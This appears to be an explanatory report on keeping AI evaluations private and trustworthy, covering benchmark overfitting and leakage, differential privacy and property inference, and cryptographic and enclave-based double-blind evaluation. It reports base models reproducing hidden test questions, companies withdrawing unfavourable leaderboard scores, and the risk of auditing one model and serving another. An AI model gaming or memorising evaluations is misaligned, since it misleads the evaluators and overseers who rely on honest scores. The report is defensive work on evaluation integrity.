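ARC-AGI-2, the 2025 version, has 120 fully private puzzles and 120 semi-private ones that its organisers send to commercial models. Each puzzle in a set of 120 is worth about 0.8 percentage points, so releasing a single score with ε = 0.1 would need Laplace noise with a scale of about eight points. That much noise would make most comparisons useless. The organisers limit access instead of adding noise.

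The organisers had reason to worry about reuse. By 2024, they had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private puzzles of the first version, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026). If the puzzles had been yes/no questions with exact scores, 10,000 random lists of answers would have been enough to recover nearly every correct answer. But the puzzles ask for whole grids of coloured cells, so random guessing would not reveal the answers. The organisers reported a risk of overfitting rather than an attack.

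The ARC Prize 2025 competition received 15,154 entries from 1,455 teams. The live leaderboard used the semi-private puzzles, and the organisers scored entries on the fully private ones only once, at the end (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC Prize 2025* rules page, 2025). Teams therefore couldn't adjust their entries to the private scores. The winner solved 24% of the private puzzles.

For commercial models, ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC Prize Verified* sets these rules:

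- Companies must agree not to retain any of the test data.
- The foundation uses a single run for each score, and companies cannot use its tests as a development tool.
- It releases a new version of the benchmark about once a year, because it accepts that some semi-private puzzles may leak over time.
- It compares scores on public and semi-private puzzles. For outside submissions on ARC-AGI-2, it accepts a new score only if the two are within three points.

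The last rule resembles Thresholdout's comparison but lacks the noise and the limit on answers, so the theorem doesn't apply. Chance can also easily produce a difference of three percentage points, which is fewer than four of the 120 puzzles.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation declined to run Claude Fable 5 on its private puzzles because of a data-retention requirement. The foundation did test another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5, which scored 90.4% on the semi-private puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, according to the foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

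Other evaluators also compare public and hidden questions. *NitiBench+* (2026), a test of Thai law with 1,670 questions, ranks models on a part that its developers never publish and checks the results against a validation part. For each of 13 models, the scores on the two parts differed by at most 0.16 points. A larger gap would suggest that a model had trained on the validation part, but the comparison could miss a leak that affected both.

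Evaluators can avoid reusing a test set by writing new questions. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) describes private tests that a program generates from six months of recent scientific papers in eight fields. One task is to put fragments of a paper back in order. Writing new questions works for subjects where a program can easily produce good ones, but it is much harder for puzzles that people have to invent and test by hand.

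### Hidden trials and leaked questions

Rationing fails if some developers get many more trials than others. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that a few companies could privately test several versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, and withdraw scores they didn't like. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. If all 27 had been equally good, with independent random errors in their ratings, the top-rated one would have looked about two standard errors better than it was. A DP budget would have to count every private trial, including those whose scores never became public.

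Companies also learned from the votes and prompts themselves. The study estimates that Google received 19.2% of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4%. In its experiments, even limited extra data of this kind improved results on a related test by up to 112% in relative terms. Adding noise to the published rankings would not have prevented this, because the companies had the users' prompts.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) reports signs that AI agents recall hidden tests, but its direct evidence is about base models, which have not been fine-tuned. Across 20 benchmarks, some of these models reproduced complete questions and reference answers that were not in their prompts. Giving no credit for the leaked questions substantially lowered some models' scores and changed their ranking.

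## Can facts about what a model can do be kept private?

Differential privacy is badly suited to hiding what a model can do. A capability is a pattern across many tasks, and differential privacy is designed to publish such patterns while hiding single records. Later definitions of privacy cover facts about a whole dataset, and an owner can apply them to a capability. But none of them lets an owner hide a capability while selling it to the public. Secrecy works better for models that outsiders cannot use, and for the details behind a published result.

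### A pass rate on 1,000 tasks

Suppose an evaluator gives a model 1,000 tasks that involve finding security flaws, and the model solves 620. Each outcome is a record, so two sets of results are neighbours if they differ in one outcome. Changing one outcome moves the pass rate by 0.001. At ε = 0.1, the Laplace noise has a scale of 0.001/0.1 = 0.01, or one percentage point, and the published rate is within three points of 62% in 95% of cases. The sampling error in a test of this size is about as large.

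The noise hides each outcome well. Someone who is 50% sure that the model solved a particular task can become at most 52.5% sure after seeing the published rate. But the rate still clearly shows the model's capability, since a published rate of 62% is e^42 times as likely if the true rate is 62% as if it is 20%.

For all 1,000 outcomes together, group privacy allows a factor of e^100, a number with 44 digits. To reduce that factor to e^0.1, the evaluator would need to add noise with a scale of 1,000 percentage points to a figure between 0 and 100. Adding tasks makes the capability easier to see, because with 10,000 tasks and the same ε for each, the noise is usually below 0.3 points.

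Adding noise to the evaluator's report also doesn't stop customers from running their own tests. In the earlier example, one model solves 80% of a class of security tasks and its twin solves 5%. Suppose a customer thinks they are equally likely to have either model. If they try one task and conclude that the model has the skill only if it succeeds, they will be right 87.5% of the time. If they try five independent tasks and require at least two successes, they will be right 98.5% of the time.

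### Facts about a whole training set

Researchers have studied a similar problem for training data. Property inference attacks use a trained model to recover a fact about its whole training set, such as the share of patients who are women. Suri and Evans (2021) note in *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks* that such attacks are hard to distinguish from the purpose of statistical machine learning, which is to capture the statistical properties of a distribution.

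*Hacking Smart Machines with Smarter Ones* (2013), by Ateniese, Felici and colleagues, introduced the attack. The researchers trained speech recognisers on recordings with known accents, then trained a second program to tell from a recogniser's internal numbers whether its speakers had Indian accents. Using only the five most revealing speech sounds, this program classified 306 of 314 test items correctly. The training sets were strongly one-sided, which made the task easier than estimating a proportion. Ateniese and colleagues argue that DP cannot prevent this leak because it protects individual records.

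*Dissecting Distribution Inference* (Suri, Lu and colleagues, 2022) tested that argument on models that predict income from census data. The attacker tries to tell whether women made up half of the training data or some other share. The attacker trains one group of models on data with each share, gives them the same inputs as the target model, and checks which group's predicted probabilities are closer to the target's. The table gives results for an attacker who trains with the same DP settings as the owner. The last column uses the paper's own measure, which compares the leak with seeing records from the training distribution directly.

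| Owner's training | Attacker's average accuracy | Leak, in equivalent records |
|---|---|---|
| Without DP | 82.5% | 4.2 |
| ε = 1.0 | 86.4% | 2.9 |
| ε = 0.12 | 91.5% | 4.8 |

DP training gave no consistent protection. The attack's accuracy fell when the attacker's models were trained without DP, but Suri and colleagues suspect that the mismatch between those models and the DP-trained target partly caused the drop. Developers who release DP models often publish their privacy budgets, so an attacker could train models with the same budget.

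The attack is simple against some language models. In *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on 6,500 conversations between patients and doctors, in which 30%, 50% or 70% of the patients were women. They then had each model write thousands of new conversations and used the share with female patients as their estimate. For a Llama 3 model trained on both sides of the conversation, the estimates were off by 0.6 to 1.3 percentage points on average, and 500 samples were enough to bring the error below two points. When the model was trained only to write the doctor's answers, the same attack was off by 6 to 24 points, because patients usually reveal their sex in the question.

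Those models had no DP. In *QuanText*, Wang, Lin and Fanti (2026) ran a similar count on synthetic text they generated with DP. The attacker's error stayed low and hardly changed between ε = 1 and ε = 4, which they attribute to the noise cancelling out over many records.

An owner who knows which fact to hide can do better by changing that fact. Suri and colleagues found that resampling the training data to a different proportion was highly effective. Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks*, leave the data unchanged and train the finished model to write about, say, women and men in a chosen ratio. This counters an attacker who counts the model's outputs, but Huang, Yadav and colleagues consider it generally infeasible to make every possible attack give the chosen ratio. *Lessons Learned* (2022) likewise reports that removing a property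 from a finished model stopped specific attackers but did not generalise to others.

These defences can keep the service useful because the secret usually has little to do with it. A medical chatbot can give good advice regardless of what share of the patients in its training data were women. A capability is different because customers pay to use it, so hiding it would make the service less useful.

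### Pufferfish

Pufferfish, a generalisation of DP, lets an owner name the secret directly. As *Pufferfish Privacy Mechanisms for Correlated Data* (2016) explains, the owner chooses three things: the facts to protect, the pairs of facts that an attacker should not be able to tell apart, and a set Θ of beliefs that an attacker may hold about how the data arose. For every belief θ in Θ, every pair of secrets s₁ and s₂, and every set S of outputs, the procedure M must satisfy

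Pr[M(X) ∈ S | s₁, θ] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(X) ∈ S | s₂, θ],

and the same with s₁ and s₂ swapped. Here X is the data. Its randomness counts in these probabilities, whereas in DP only the procedure is random.

In the pass-rate example, the amount of noise needed depends on how attackers believe the outcomes are related. Suppose the secret is still whether the model solved one particular task. If attackers believe that outcomes are independent, noise with a scale of one percentage point is enough at ε = 0.1. But the 1,000 tasks may come in families of ten near-identical variants, and attackers may believe that a model solves either all ten or none. Changing one outcome then changes ten, so the noise has to be ten times larger. If attackers believe that the model solves either all 1,000 tasks or none, the scale is again 1,000 percentage points.

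For a capability, s₁ could be "the model solves 80% of these tasks" and s₂ "it solves 5%". In public use, protecting this pair limits the model's success rate to 13.6% for a single answer at ε = 1, the same limit as in the earlier comparison of the model with its twin.

Another problem is that Pufferfish guarantees do not always add up across separate releases the way DP budgets do. Suppose a dataset contains a secret bit and a second bit that, as far as attackers know, is a fair coin toss. One release reveals whether the two bits are equal, and another reveals the second bit. An attacker learns nothing about the secret from either release alone but can work it out from both. *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy* (2026) studies this problem, which matters for any service that answers millions of questions.

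### Distribution privacy

Chen and Ohrimenko (2022), in *Protecting Global Properties of Datasets with Distribution Privacy Mechanisms*, use a simpler definition for such facts. The owner lists the probability distributions that could have produced the data and chooses which pairs to make hard to tell apart. For each chosen pair θ₁ and θ₂,

Pr[M(X) ∈ S | θ₁] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(X) ∈ S | θ₂] + δ.

In one of their examples, a government wants to publish a summary of its census without revealing the proportion of low earners more precisely than a certain margin. It pairs distributions whose proportions differ by less than that margin. If the summary has the same spread under both distributions in each pair, adding Laplace noise is enough. The scale of the noise is the largest difference between the summary's averages under any two paired distributions, divided by ε.

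Chen and Ohrimenko tested this on groups of 100 people from the 1994 US census. They published five statistics for each group, including its average age and the number of women, and tried to hide whether 45% or 55% of the group earned over $50,000. Without noise, an attacker guessed correctly 75% of the time. With noise at ε = 0.1, the attacker's accuracy fell to near 50%.

The method needs far less noise than using DP to protect all 100 records together. At ε = 1, its overall error was about 35, compared with 1,540 for DP. But its error was already 177 at ε = 0.2, and none of the five statistics can exceed 100, so the settings that stopped the attack left the statistics too noisy to be of much use. A version that accounts for what attackers do not know, and adds noise only where the statistics reveal the secret, reduced the error from 177 to 70.

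An evaluator could use distribution privacy to partly hide a model's capability. To hide differences of up to five percentage points at ε = 1, the evaluator adds noise with a scale of five points to the pass rate. The published rate then hardly distinguishes a model that solves 60% of tasks from one that solves 65%. But a published rate can still be about 163,000 times as likely for a model that solves 80% as for one that solves 20%. Hiding that difference as well would raise the scale to 60 points and make the published rate useless. In both cases, the noise protects only the published rate, so customers can still measure the difference unless the service also adds noise to its answers.

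### Maximal leakage

Maximal leakage measures how much an output improves an attacker's best guess. Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, define it as the largest factor by which seeing an output Y can raise the chance of guessing any function of the secret X, usually written as a logarithm. For a secret and an output with finitely many possible values, it equals

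L = log Σ_y max_x Pr[Y = y | X = x].

It is the sum of each possible output's probability under the secret that makes that output most likely. For the model and its twin, "solved" has a probability of at most 0.80 and "not solved" at most 0.95. The sum is 1.75, so one task can raise the chance of guessing the secret correctly from 50% to 87.5%, as in the customer's test.

This measure suits partial disclosure. If an evaluator announces only whether a pass rate exceeds a fixed limit, there are two possible outputs, each with a probability of at most 1, so the factor is at most 2. Someone who thinks every whole-number rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely has about a 1% chance of guessing the right one before the announcement and at most 2% afterwards. But if they have a 50% chance of guessing a yes/no fact, such as whether the model has a certain skill, doubling that chance gives certainty,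 so a small factor protects the exact rate much better than it protects a yes/no fact.

*Statistic Maximal Leakage* (2024) narrows the measure to one specified secret, such as a proportion. QuanText is designed to limit this kind of leakage in published text. It prepares γ possible distributions of the text's attributes, randomly picks one of the k closest to the true distribution, and has a language model rewrite the text to match it. For a single attribute, under idealised conditions, an attacker's chance of guessing the secret rises by at most a factor of γ/k.

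In tests on political tweets, lowering γ/k from 12 to 2 raised the attacker's error from about 1 to 10 percentage points, while a combined score for the text's usefulness fell only from 0.85 to 0.77. Hiding a model's skill this way would reduce its usefulness more, because the company's customers would get wrong answers or refusals.

### PAC privacy

Differential privacy adds enough noise for the worst pair of neighbours. PAC privacy, short for "probably approximately correct", instead adds noise according to how much an output typically varies between the possible secrets. Xiao and Devadas (2022), in *PAC Privacy*, define it through an attacker who knows the distribution D of possible secrets and the procedure M but not the secret X itself. A function ρ determines what counts as a successful guess. The procedure is private at level δ if no attacker who sees M(X) can produce a guess X̃ with

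Pr[ρ(X̃, X) = 1] ≥ 1 − δ.

The owner enforces this by limiting the mutual information I between the secret and the output, a measure of how much the output reveals on average. If an attacker's best chance of success is p₀ before seeing the output and p afterwards, then

p ln(p/p₀) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀)) ≤ I.

In an example from Xiao and Devadas, an attacker starts with a 1% chance of identifying a record among 100 possibilities. With I = 1, that chance rises to at most 36%.

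The approach can protect training data while keeping predictions accurate. *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy* (Zhu, Sridhar and Devadas, 2026) describes a way to hide which images from a pool were used to train a classifier. For each question, the method compares the predictions of models trained on different possible subsets of the pool and adds noise according to how much they differ. The protection holds even when attackers choose questions based on earlier answers, and the limits on how much each answer can reveal add up to a limit for all of them. On a standard image test, a service could give a million answers with 87.79% accuracy, while an attacker with a 50% chance of guessing whether an image was in the training data could raise that chance to at most 51.08%.

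A million useful answers are possible because the predictions hardly depend on the secret. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) extends the idea to generated text, with noise that depends on how much the outputs of an ensemble of models differ. If every model in the ensemble can find security flaws, they will all report that a flaw exists, so the method adds little noise and does not hide the skill.

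The owner could instead name the skill as the secret. For a single number, the method adds Gaussian noise with variance Var/(2I), where Var is the variance of the number across the possible secrets and I is the limit on how much information the published number may reveal about the secret. Suppose an evaluator publishes a pass rate that outsiders think is equally likely to be 80% or 5%. Keeping their chance of guessing the right rate below 75% requires noise with a standard deviation of about 73 percentage points. If the possible rates had a standard deviation of only half a point, noise of about one point would satisfy the same limit on information.

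### Inspecting a warhead without seeing its design

Partial disclosure is more promising when an outsider needs the answer to only one question. Nuclear arms inspectors face this problem when they have to confirm that an object is a real warhead without learning how it is built. Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014), in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, proposed a solution based on neutron beams. "Zero-knowledge" means that the inspector learns whether the claim is true and nothing else. With illustrative numbers, the procedure works like this:

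1. The two sides agree on a reference warhead, for instance one that the inspector picks from a deployed missile.
2. The host secretly prepares two identical sets of neutron detectors. If the reference lets 1,200 neutrons through to a certain detector, the host preloads that detector with a count of 3,800. Where 3,000 neutrons get through, the preload is 2,000.
3. The inspector chooses at random which set to place behind the reference and which behind the object under inspection.
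4. Both objects are exposed to the same neutron beam, and each detector adds the new neutrons to its preload. If the objects match, every detector should read about 5,000.

Random variation makes a reading of 5,000 uncertain by only about 71, so a fake that let through 2,000 neutrons instead of 1,200 would stand out with a reading of 5,800. A host could adjust one set of preloads to suit the fake, but the inspector would place that set behind the real warhead half the time. Over five rounds, the host would escape detection about 3% of the time. An honest host reveals nothing about the design, because the inspector already knows that every reading should be about 5,000.

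The method shows that two objects match, so it works only if the reference is genuine. An AI evaluator rarely has a reference model for a dangerous capability. The evaluator could instead ask whether the pass rate is below an agreed limit, which reveals little about the exact rate. But the limit has to stay fixed, because someone who could choose a new limit after each answer could find the rate to within one percentage point in seven answers. The evaluator also needs evidence that the tested model is the one the company uses, which zero-knowledge proofs of test results could provide.

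### What developers may redact

California law already allows partial disclosure, through redaction rather than a mathematical method. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. They may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as the concerns behind it allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

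Companies that sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) give the EU's AI Office a full report on each model that may pose systemic risks. When publication is necessary to assess or reduce those risks, they also publish a summary, from which they may remove sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken their safeguards.

Both sets of rules allow a company to withhold the tasks, the prompts and the steps that made an attack work. The company would find it harder to justify redacting a general success rate as a trade secret when any customer could measure it.

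A redaction can reveal a capability. Suppose a company publishes its success rate on biological weapons tasks when the rate is low and redacts it when the rate is high. Readers who know this policy can tell from a redaction that the rate is high. To avoid this, the company has to decide what to redact before it sees the results, and keep to that decision whatever they are.

### The case for secrecy and the case for disclosure

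A company may have sound reasons to keep capability information private. Attackers could use detailed results to find the tasks a model helps with most and avoid many failed attempts. Rivals could use them to learn which training methods are worth copying. Similar reasons apply to training data. Huang and colleagues (2025) mention a company that does not want to reveal that it mainly serves low-income customers, and a hospital that fears stigma if people learn how many of its patients have HIV. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) argues that property inference rarely reveals anything about a specific person, though it may embarrass the model's producer. On that view, secrecy mostly benefits the organisation, and the public's interest in knowing may outweigh that benefit.

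There is a strong case for disclosing the general capabilities of a model in public use. Attackers can test the model themselves and may need only a handful of tasks. Secrecy would mainly affect people who don't run such tests, including many who must prepare for misuse. For example, software maintainers who know that a model finds security flaws can look for flaws in their own code first. Publishing the model's success rate also gives outside researchers a claim to check. The tasks and methods used to measure that rate are better candidates for secrecy, because attackers would have to work them out for themselves.

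The owner of an unreleased model can keep a capability secret because outsiders cannot test the model. But this also means outsiders cannot discover a danger that the owner has missed or ignored. California's law addresses this by requiring large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The law exempts these summaries from public records requests, so officials can learn about a dangerous capability without the company disclosing it publicly.

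## What do encrypted and sealed computation hide about a model?

An evaluator can test a model on secret questions without the developer seeing the questions or the evaluator seeing the weights. Several methods allow this at least in part, and one, sealed hardware, is fast enough for commercial models. These methods hide what goes into a computation but don't limit what the result reveals. A customer of an encrypted service can therefore train a copy of the model on its answers, just as they could with an ordinary service.

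### Input privacy and output privacy

*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes input privacy from output privacy. Input privacy lets someone process information without seeing it. Output privacy prevents the person who receives the result from working out more about the inputs than they were meant to learn. When you post a letter, the envelope gives you input privacy against the postal service, but you get output privacy against the reader only by leaving things out of the letter. Trask and colleagues name differential privacy as the chief technical tool for output privacy.

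They call the overall goal structured transparency, in which a system enforces agreed rules about who can learn what, when, and what they can do with it. Besides the two kinds of privacy, this requires checking where the inputs came from, checking that the computation was correct, and controlling who may change the rules.

Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 secret questions, a developer has a language model with secret weights, and both want to reveal only how many questions the model answers correctly. Input privacy keeps the questions and the weights hidden. But the evaluator also needs evidence that the developer supplied the model it sells, and the developer needs evidence that the evaluator's program computes a score and doesn't copy the weights.

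The traditional solution is a third party that both sides trust. In July, NIST launched a programme in which developers can submit models for testing on data that no model was trained on, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026). But a third party that holds both secrets could leak or misuse them, so researchers have looked for ways to replace that trust with cryptography or special hardware.

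### Computing on shares

Secure multi-party computation splits the numbers in a calculation into random-looking shares. The evaluator's computer and the developer's computer each work on their own shares, and they recombine only the shares of the final result. For example, they could multiply 7, a number from a question, by 12, a weight, with both computers keeping only the last two digits of every result.

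1. Before the test, a helper gives the evaluator the random numbers 30 and 90 and gives the developer 55 and 60. The helper chose them so that 90 + 60 and 30 × 55 both end in 50.
2. The evaluator sends 7 − 30, which becomes 77 after adding 100. The developer sends 12 − 55, which becomes 57.
3. The evaluator computes 7 × 57 + 90 = 489 and keeps 89. The developer computes 55 × 77 + 60 = 4,295 and keeps 95.
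4. The shares 89 and 95 add up to 184, which ends in 84, the product of 7 and 12.

The developer learns nothing from 77 because it doesn't know the 30 that the evaluator subtracted, and the evaluator learns nothing from 57 for the same reason. In a full run, the computers would carry their shares through the whole network and the grading, and combine them only to obtain the score.

Multi-party computation is slow and requires a lot of communication between the computers. In *TRUCE*, Rajore, Chandran and colleagues (2024) ran Llama2-7B, a model with seven billion weights, on a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Each passage took 0.053 seconds without protection and 12.3 seconds with multi-party computation, about 230 times as long. At those speeds, the test's 5,153 passages would take 17.6 hours instead of under five minutes, and the two computers would exchange about 199,000 gigabytes.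 A model that reasons before it answers would take far longer, because it needs another pass through the network for every token it writes.

More recent systems are somewhat faster. *FuseFSS* (2026) reports running BERT-large, a much smaller and older language model, on 128 tokens in 3.0 seconds, compared with 4.0 seconds for Sigma, the system Rajore and colleagues used. Each run uses up 37 gigabytes of random key material, which the parties have to prepare in advance.

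Neither side has to trust the other with its secret. But if a helper supplies the random numbers, the helper must not pass them on, because a developer who knew the 30 could recover the 7. Rajore and colleagues add that the most efficient systems assume both sides follow the protocol, and that both know the model's architecture. The protocol also can't verify that the developer entered the weights of the model it sells.

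### Computing on encrypted questions

With homomorphic encryption, the developer runs the model on encrypted questions it can't read. In a toy version, the evaluator picks a secret key, say 1,001, and encrypts the number 7 by adding a random multiple of the key, such as 4 × 1,001, which gives 4,011. The developer multiplies this by the weight 12 and returns 48,132. The evaluator divides by 1,001 and keeps the remainder, 84, which is 7 × 12.

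Anyone who compared a few encrypted numbers could find the key of this toy scheme. Real schemes prevent that by adding a small random error to each encrypted number. The error grows with every operation, so the developer's computer has to run a slow refreshing step before the error gets large enough to make the result wrong.

Running language models on encrypted input has only recently become feasible. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a system called Themis to run all 32 layers of an eight-billion-weight model on an encrypted input of 128 tokens, with a single NVIDIA H100 data-centre chip. *Cerium* (2025) describes a system that splits the work across several chips and also handles 128 tokens with a model of that size. Its developers checked the results on multiple-choice questions because the system couldn't process enough tokens for standard benchmarks.

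In the example test, the weights would stay on the developer's servers, where the evaluator could not steal them. But the evaluator holds the key and can decrypt everything that comes back. To reveal only the score, the developer would also have to grade the answers in encrypted form, against an encrypted answer key. The error in the returned numbers can also depend on the weights, so the developer has to add more error to hide that dependence. As with multi-party computation, encryption alone doesn't show which model the developer ran.

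### Proving a score

Zero-knowledge proofs address that problem. As in the warhead inspection, the person checking learns that a claim is true and nothing else. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, use them to show that a model with secret weights earned a stated score:

1. The developer publishes a hash of the weights, a short fingerprint that commits the developer to them without revealing them.
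2. The developer runs the model on each question in the ordinary way and stores the answer.
3. For each answer, the developer computes a proof that weights with this hash turn the question into that answer.
4. The developer combines the proofs into one that shows only the number of correct answers.
5. Later, a customer who doubts that an answer came from the tested model can ask for a proof with the same hash.

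The fourth step is optional. A developer who skips it publishes all the answers along with the proofs, and South and colleagues warn that somebody could train a copy of the model on those answers.

Anyone can check a proof in seconds, but making one is slow. The table gives South and colleagues' results for four small networks. Proving time depends mainly on the number of arithmetic operations, so the language model takes about 20 times as long as an image generator with four times as many weights.

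| Network | Weights | Operations | Time to prove | Time to check | Size of proving key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network for digits | 3,600 | 3,500 | 0.3 s | 0.02 s | 14 MB |
| Small image classifier | 19,800 | 68,600 | 3.1 s | 0.03 s | 390 MB |
| Image generator | 1.1 million | 12.6 million | 142 s | 0.42 s | 16 GB |
| Small language model | 250,000 | 51.4 million | 2,781 s | 2.69 s | 219 GB |

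The 2,781 seconds, or 46 minutes, cover a single token from a tiny model. A specialised system called zkLLM is much faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds to make a proof and 2.4 seconds to check one on Llama-2-7B, which has 28,000 times as many weights as the tiny model. Proving long answers still takes too long for most purposes. *DiFR* (2025) cites an estimate of 18 days to prove 2,000 tokens from a 13-billion-weight model. The developer can shorten the wait by proving different tokens on different machines, and can give customers the answer first and the proof later.

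One kind of proof takes less computation but reveals some of the model's weights. In the main method of *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, the developer commits to all the intermediate values of a run, which takes 5.8 milliseconds, and then reveals those along a path through the network. Checking takes 12 milliseconds. The proof must include the weights on that path, which account for about half of its 3.4 megabytes. At that rate, revealing every weight of a seven-billion-weight model stored at 16 bits per weight would take at least 8,000 proofs. A company that answers millions of questions could not safely provide such proofs on request.

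*FlashProve-Next* (November 2026) describes a system for commercial services that avoids this leak. The developer commits to the weights when it publishes the model, and the system masks every value that depends on them with fresh randomness for each proof. Unlike DP, the guarantee has no privacy budget that successive proofs use up.

A zero-knowledge proof does not hide the evaluator's questions from the developer, who has to run the model on them to make the proof. South and colleagues' method assumes a public benchmark. An evaluator could send the questions only after the developer has committed to the weights. The developer could not train that model on them, so the score would be sound, but the questions would no longer be secret when the next model is tested.

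Commitments can also help check a secret test's questions, which may be bad. Rajore and colleagues suggest that the evaluator commit to each question separately. An auditor then picks 100 at random, and the evaluator reveals them. If fewer than 95% of all the questions were good, the chance that all 100 would pass is at most about 0.6%. The check does show those 100 questions to the auditor.

### Sealed hardware

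A sealed computer, or secure enclave, runs a program that even the machine's owner can't look into. The chip encrypts everything the program keeps in memory, with a key that it creates at the start and destroys at the end. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how two parties who distrust each other can use one:

1. As the enclave starts, the chip hashes each layer of its software. It signs the list of hashes with a secret key that goes back to the factory. This signed report is called an attestation.
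2. The evaluator and the developer each check the signature and compare the hashes with those of the software they agreed on.
3. The evaluator sends the encrypted questions and the developer sends the encrypted weights. Only this enclave can decrypt them.
4. The program runs the model, releases the agreed result and shuts down.

The hashes are useful only if both sides know what the software does, so ideally anyone can rebuild it from public source code and get the same hashes. But the developer may want to hide part of the code that runs the model, and the evaluator may want to hide part of the grading code. Trask and colleagues let each side black out passages, as long as the hidden code calls only approved functions that can't send data out of the enclave.

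Sealing a modern AI chip slows it very little. In Rajore and colleagues' test with Llama2-7B, sealing raised the time per passage from 0.0530 to 0.0535 seconds. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) measured a 4 to 8% loss of speed on sealed H100s, with smaller losses for larger inputs.

Enclaves without such chips are much slower. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) ran Llama-3.1-8B in an Amazon enclave that could use only ordinary processors. It produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on an unsealed graphics chip, and 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12. They also had to compress the model's weights to four bits each to fit it into the enclave's memory. The compressed model scored 51.4% on the MMLU exam questions, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model, so the audit partly measured the effects of compression.

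Their design also checks that customers get the model that was audited. The enclave signs a statement containing hashes of the model, the test and the score, and publishes it in a public log. When a customer later sends a prompt, another enclave confirms that the model answering has the same hash as the audited model. This prevents a developer from submitting a cautious model for the audit and selling a different one.

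### From a trial run to a commercial model

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, first tried this with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute in 2024. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe the trial in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. It used the public GPT-2 in place of a secret model and five rows of a biology dataset in place of a secret test. With everyone on one call, the process took 28 minutes. Moving the files, running the model and returning the results took only 71 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run. Both sides could see the model's architecture.

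OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes two tests of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a commercial model that Google DeepMind supplied in 2026. It states that neither evaluator could see the weights and that Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the responses. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested the model on prompts about subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. These prompts came from AILuminate, a benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons, and belonged to a reserve set that no model had ever processed. Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested the model for harmful content in a local context.

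The test ran on a single H100 in Google's cloud. Trask and colleagues publish neither scores nor running times, but they are open about three gaps:

- Replacing all of Google's proprietary code with public code would have been too much work, so nobody outside Google could check everything that ran in the enclave. AVERI knew this and accepted it.
- Outsiders could not independently rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm its hashes.
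- Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

An enclave normally protects its users unless the cloud provider and the chip's manufacturer work together against them. In this pilot, Google was the cloud provider, the developer of the model and part of the verification process. The pilot shows that large organisations can agree on such a test and complete it, but Google's several roles make it weaker evidence that the prompts would have been safe if Google had tried to read them.

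NIST has also arranged to run evaluations with OpenMined's software. Larger models will be harder to test because they need many chips, and the pattern of messages between the chips could reveal something about the model.

### Attacks on the hardware

CENSUS's *Challenging the boundaries of confidential computing for AI* reports a security firm's test of the same combination, Intel's sealed processors with H100s in Google's cloud. The firm found that basic isolation and attestation worked as intended, but it found weaknesses that need attention.

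People with physical access to a machine are a more serious threat. In 2025 academic researchers published several attacks, including Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, that place a cheap device between the processor and its memory. TEE.fail recovered keys from up-to-date Intel and AMD systems, including attestation keys from Intel machines. With an attestation key, an attacker can make an unsealed computer pass as a sealed one, and both parties would then send it their secrets. Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to prevent physical attacks of this kind.

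For the example test, that reply means both sides still have to trust whoever runs the building. Schnabl and colleagues point out that running an audit on several makers' hardware makes the score more trustworthy, because a forger would have to break every system. It also makes the secrets less safe, because breaking any one system would reveal them.

The cryptographic methods don't depend on a chip maker, but they assume, without proof, that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve. The encryption scheme that Fan and colleagues use relies on a problem about noisy linear equations. South and colleagues' proofs rely on a problem about elliptic curves, which a large quantum computer could solve. Because the assumptions differ, a new algorithm that broke one of these methods might leave the others intact.

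### What the agreed output still reveals

The formal guarantee of multi-party computation shows where its protection ends. Let x be the evaluator's questions, W the developer's weights and f(x, W) the agreed output. The protocol is secure against a curious evaluator if there is a program Sim, called a simulator, such that

everything the evaluator sees ≈ Sim(x, f(x, W)),

where ≈ means that no feasible computation can tell the two apart. The simulator never has access to W. If it can imitate all the messages by using only the questions and the output, the messages can't reveal anything about the weights beyond what the output already does. But the formula places no limit on f. If the parties agreed that f should output the weights themselves, the protocol would still count as secure.

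A score reveals very little about a model's weights. A score on 1,000 questions has 1,001 possible values and takes at most ten bits to store, while eight billion weights at 16 bits each take 128 billion. In the 2026 pilot, however, AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the model's responses, so they saw the same kind of text that customers get. The small number of prompts, not the enclave, protected the model from being copied, because a few thousand responses are too few to train a good copy.

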